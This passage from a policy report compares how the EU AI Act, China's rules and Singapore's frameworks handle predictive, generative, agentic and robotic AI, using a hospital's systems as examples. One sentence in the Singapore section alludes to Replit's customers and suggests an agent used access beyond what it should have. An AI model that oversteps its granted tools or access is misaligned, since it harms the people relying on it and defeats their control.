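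The duty to mark AI-written text does little to prevent false statements in the notes that the note-drafting program produces. A hidden mark tells the doctor only that software wrote the note, which the doctor already knows. It wouldn't reveal, for example, that the patient never mentioned a penicillin allergy recorded there. The program would be high-risk only if its maker gave it a medical purpose, such as suggesting diagnoses. Otherwise, protection against false statements comes from the doctor, the hospital's own checks, and the general law on medical records and negligence.

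The follow-up agent could be in either class. The draft guidelines place software that schedules medical appointments outside the emergency-services category, so booking alone doesn't make it high-risk. But an agent that reads a kidney result and decides how soon the patient needs another test informs medical decisions and is probably a medical device. Under the draft, the provider can't classify the booking separately from the interpretation if the two work together.

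If the agent also writes to patients and answers their replies, it must be clear to them that they are dealing with AI. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on these transparency duties in July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The agent that fills cancelled appointments has the same duty and probably no other significant ones.

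For the robot, the answer depends on which part of it uses AI. A vision system that detects people and stops the motors is a safety component, but a route planner that only finds the quickest corridor is not, provided its failure can't endanger anyone. That condition could be met if a separate laser scanner stops the robot whatever route it takes. The European Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction in their discussion of product safety, and the amendment added it to the Act.

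The move to Section B also affects users' duties. The amendment lists the parts of the Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect, including risk management, logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, but it omits the article on what users of high-risk systems must do. The hospital would thus have duties under the Act to supervise its sepsis score but not its robot, even though only the robot can knock someone down. Workplace safety law covers much of this gap.

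Providers and users of AI also have a general duty to help their staff understand it. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so it no longer requires any particular level of knowledge. For the hospital, the duty means training nurses and doctors to use the score, the notes and the agent.

### China's separate rules

China has regulated AI in pieces, through rules that the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, issues with other ministries. At the start of 2026 four sets mattered most:

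| Rules on | In effect from | Coverage | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Personalised feeds, rankings, search results, dispatch of workers, generated content | Let users switch off personalisation; don't exploit personal data to charge unfair prices; register influential algorithms |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters | Verify users' identities; label content that could mislead; seek consent for editing faces and voices |
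| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; prevent prohibited content; pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion |
| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content online | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's data |

Separate rules let the regulator fit duties to each kind of system. An option to turn off personalisation is useful in a news feed but would serve no purpose in an image generator. The prohibition on exploitative pricing likewise addresses a problem with systems that predict what each customer will pay.

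But the categories overlap heavily. A public chatbot that answers questions and makes images is a generative service, its pictures are deep synthesis, and the recommendation rules also count generating content as one of the techniques they cover. Three of the four sets of rules deal with labels, and the recommendation rules touch on them as well. The regulator has reduced the duplication by having the generative rules refer to the deep-synthesis rules for labelling and to the recommendation rules for registration. This spares companies some repeated work, but they still have to read all four texts together to find out what they are required to do.

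The rules also leave gaps. A sepsis score isn't an online information service. The generative rules exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, which probably includes a hospital drafting its own notes. Chinese hospitals depend on medical-device and data-protection law for both systems. These gaps are unsurprising because the regulator is mainly concerned in all four texts with what people see and share online.

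None of the four deals specifically with agents or robots. An agent that the public can use probably counts as a generative service, but labelling its messages does not limit what it can buy or delete. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI companions that imitate human personalities, which suggests that it would also write separate rules for agents. China changes these rules often, so this account, which describes them as of the start of 2026, may be out of date.

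### Singapore's three frameworks

Singapore's approach comes closest to treating each kind of AI separately. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019 and revised in 2020, was written largely with predictive systems in mind. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility, manage their data and models, communicate with the people affected, and decide how closely a person should be involved, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A person might approve each decision, supervise and step in when necessary, or not take part at all.

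A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024. It added subjects that rarely arise with a risk score, such as where content came from, how developers use copyrighted material and how to report incidents. It also covers in more detail how responsibility is shared between the model's developer and the company that builds an app with it, because a hospital that uses a drafting program has rarely trained its model.

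In January 2026 Singapore introduced a framework for agents. Its new material is about action, and covers limiting an agent's tools and access before it starts work, giving it an identity so that others can trace what it did, choosing when a person must approve, and watching for approvers who stop paying attention. Limiting tools and access would have helped Replit's customers. There was no equivalent framework for embodied systems.

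The frameworks build on one another, so the hospital wouldn't have to choose a single label for its follow-up agent. It could use the first framework's method for judging likelihood and severity, the second's advice on false statements and the third's limits on access. Hybrid systems are easier to cover with cumulative guidance like this than with a law whose categories are mutually exclusive.

All three frameworks are voluntary, although the organisations that follow them are still bound by ordinary law on privacy, medical devices and negligence. This makes a new framework easy to publish when the technology changes, but also easy to ignore. A court couldn't punish a hospital for breaching the agentic framework by giving its agent unlimited access. Singapore's experience therefore shows that a government can write sensible separate guidance for three kinds of AI, but it doesn't show that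 separate binding rules would work as smoothly.

### The case for technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law sets duties without tying them to a technique. Supporters expect it to leave fewer gaps because it covers new kinds of systems as soon as they appear. China's experience gives them some support, because its rules on generative AI took effect only seven months after its rules on deep synthesis. Companies had to adjust twice in a year, though the short interval could also show that the regulator responded quickly.

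Neutral law also gives companies less reason to relabel their products. If only "agents" needed a regulator's approval, a company could avoid the requirement by calling its product "workflow automation", because "agent" has no agreed meaning. A duty that applies to any software able to order a blood test would be much harder to avoid by renaming the product.

By this standard, the AI Act is only partly neutral, because it treats different kinds of AI alike but separates AI from other software. A hand-designed scoring chart and a trained model can miss the same case of sepsis, but only the trained model comes under the Act. Medical-device law is more neutral because it covers both and requires each to be safe for its medical purpose.

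The objection to a single law is that a duty broad enough to cover every system may be too vague to follow. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. A hospital can judge a sepsis score by the share of cases it catches and the number of false alarms. An agent's success rate depends heavily on the task, and a robot could complete 99 deliveries out of 100 and injure someone on the last. "Accurate" therefore covers three different measurements, and a company could meet the requirement using the wrong one. The duty to mark generated notes is well meant, but it misses the main danger.

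Broad rules can also burden harmless systems. The Act exempts narrow and preparatory tasks for this reason, but a provider that claims an exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system. Well-drafted narrow rules avoid that work, but badly drafted ones create different work, as the Chinese chatbot's overlapping duties show.

Lawmakers can combine a broad law with specific tests. The Act tries to do this by setting general requirements and having European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting them. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. In principle, the standards could contain one test for systems that produce scores and another for agents, while the law stays the same. So far, the weak point has been getting the standards written.

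### Costs so far and costs predicted

The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) notes that the Commission's own guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were due on 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. More than 110 European businesses had meanwhile called for a two-year pause.

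Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because standards were missing and national authorities were being set up slowly. They also acknowledged that the burden on companies had been heavier than expected. The postponement delays the rules for the listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12 months, so patients and job applicants wait longer for whatever protection the rules would give.

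The law's breadth may have added to the delay, but the record doesn't let us separate that effect from the ordinary difficulty of writing technical rules for the first time. The chapter on general-purpose models, which deals with one type of technology, started on time, but it had no official standards either. Companies relied on a code of practice that arrived about two months late, and the Commission still hadn't requested standards for these models by October 2026. A separate law for predictive systems would also have needed standards and inspectors.

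*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, a company that sold one sepsis score to 100 hospitals could spread the cost at €404 per hospital, while a hospital that built its own would pay the full amount. If the estimate is about right, the Act will favour large suppliers over hospitals that develop their own tools. No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so we can't yet check what they cost or whether they prevent the injuries and unfair decisions they are meant to prevent.

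In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the 2026 changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. This is largely true for a company that sells recruitment software, whose duties are much the same but apply later. It is less true for the maker of a delivery robot, whose AI requirements will now come from a different law that the Commission has until August 2028 to finish.
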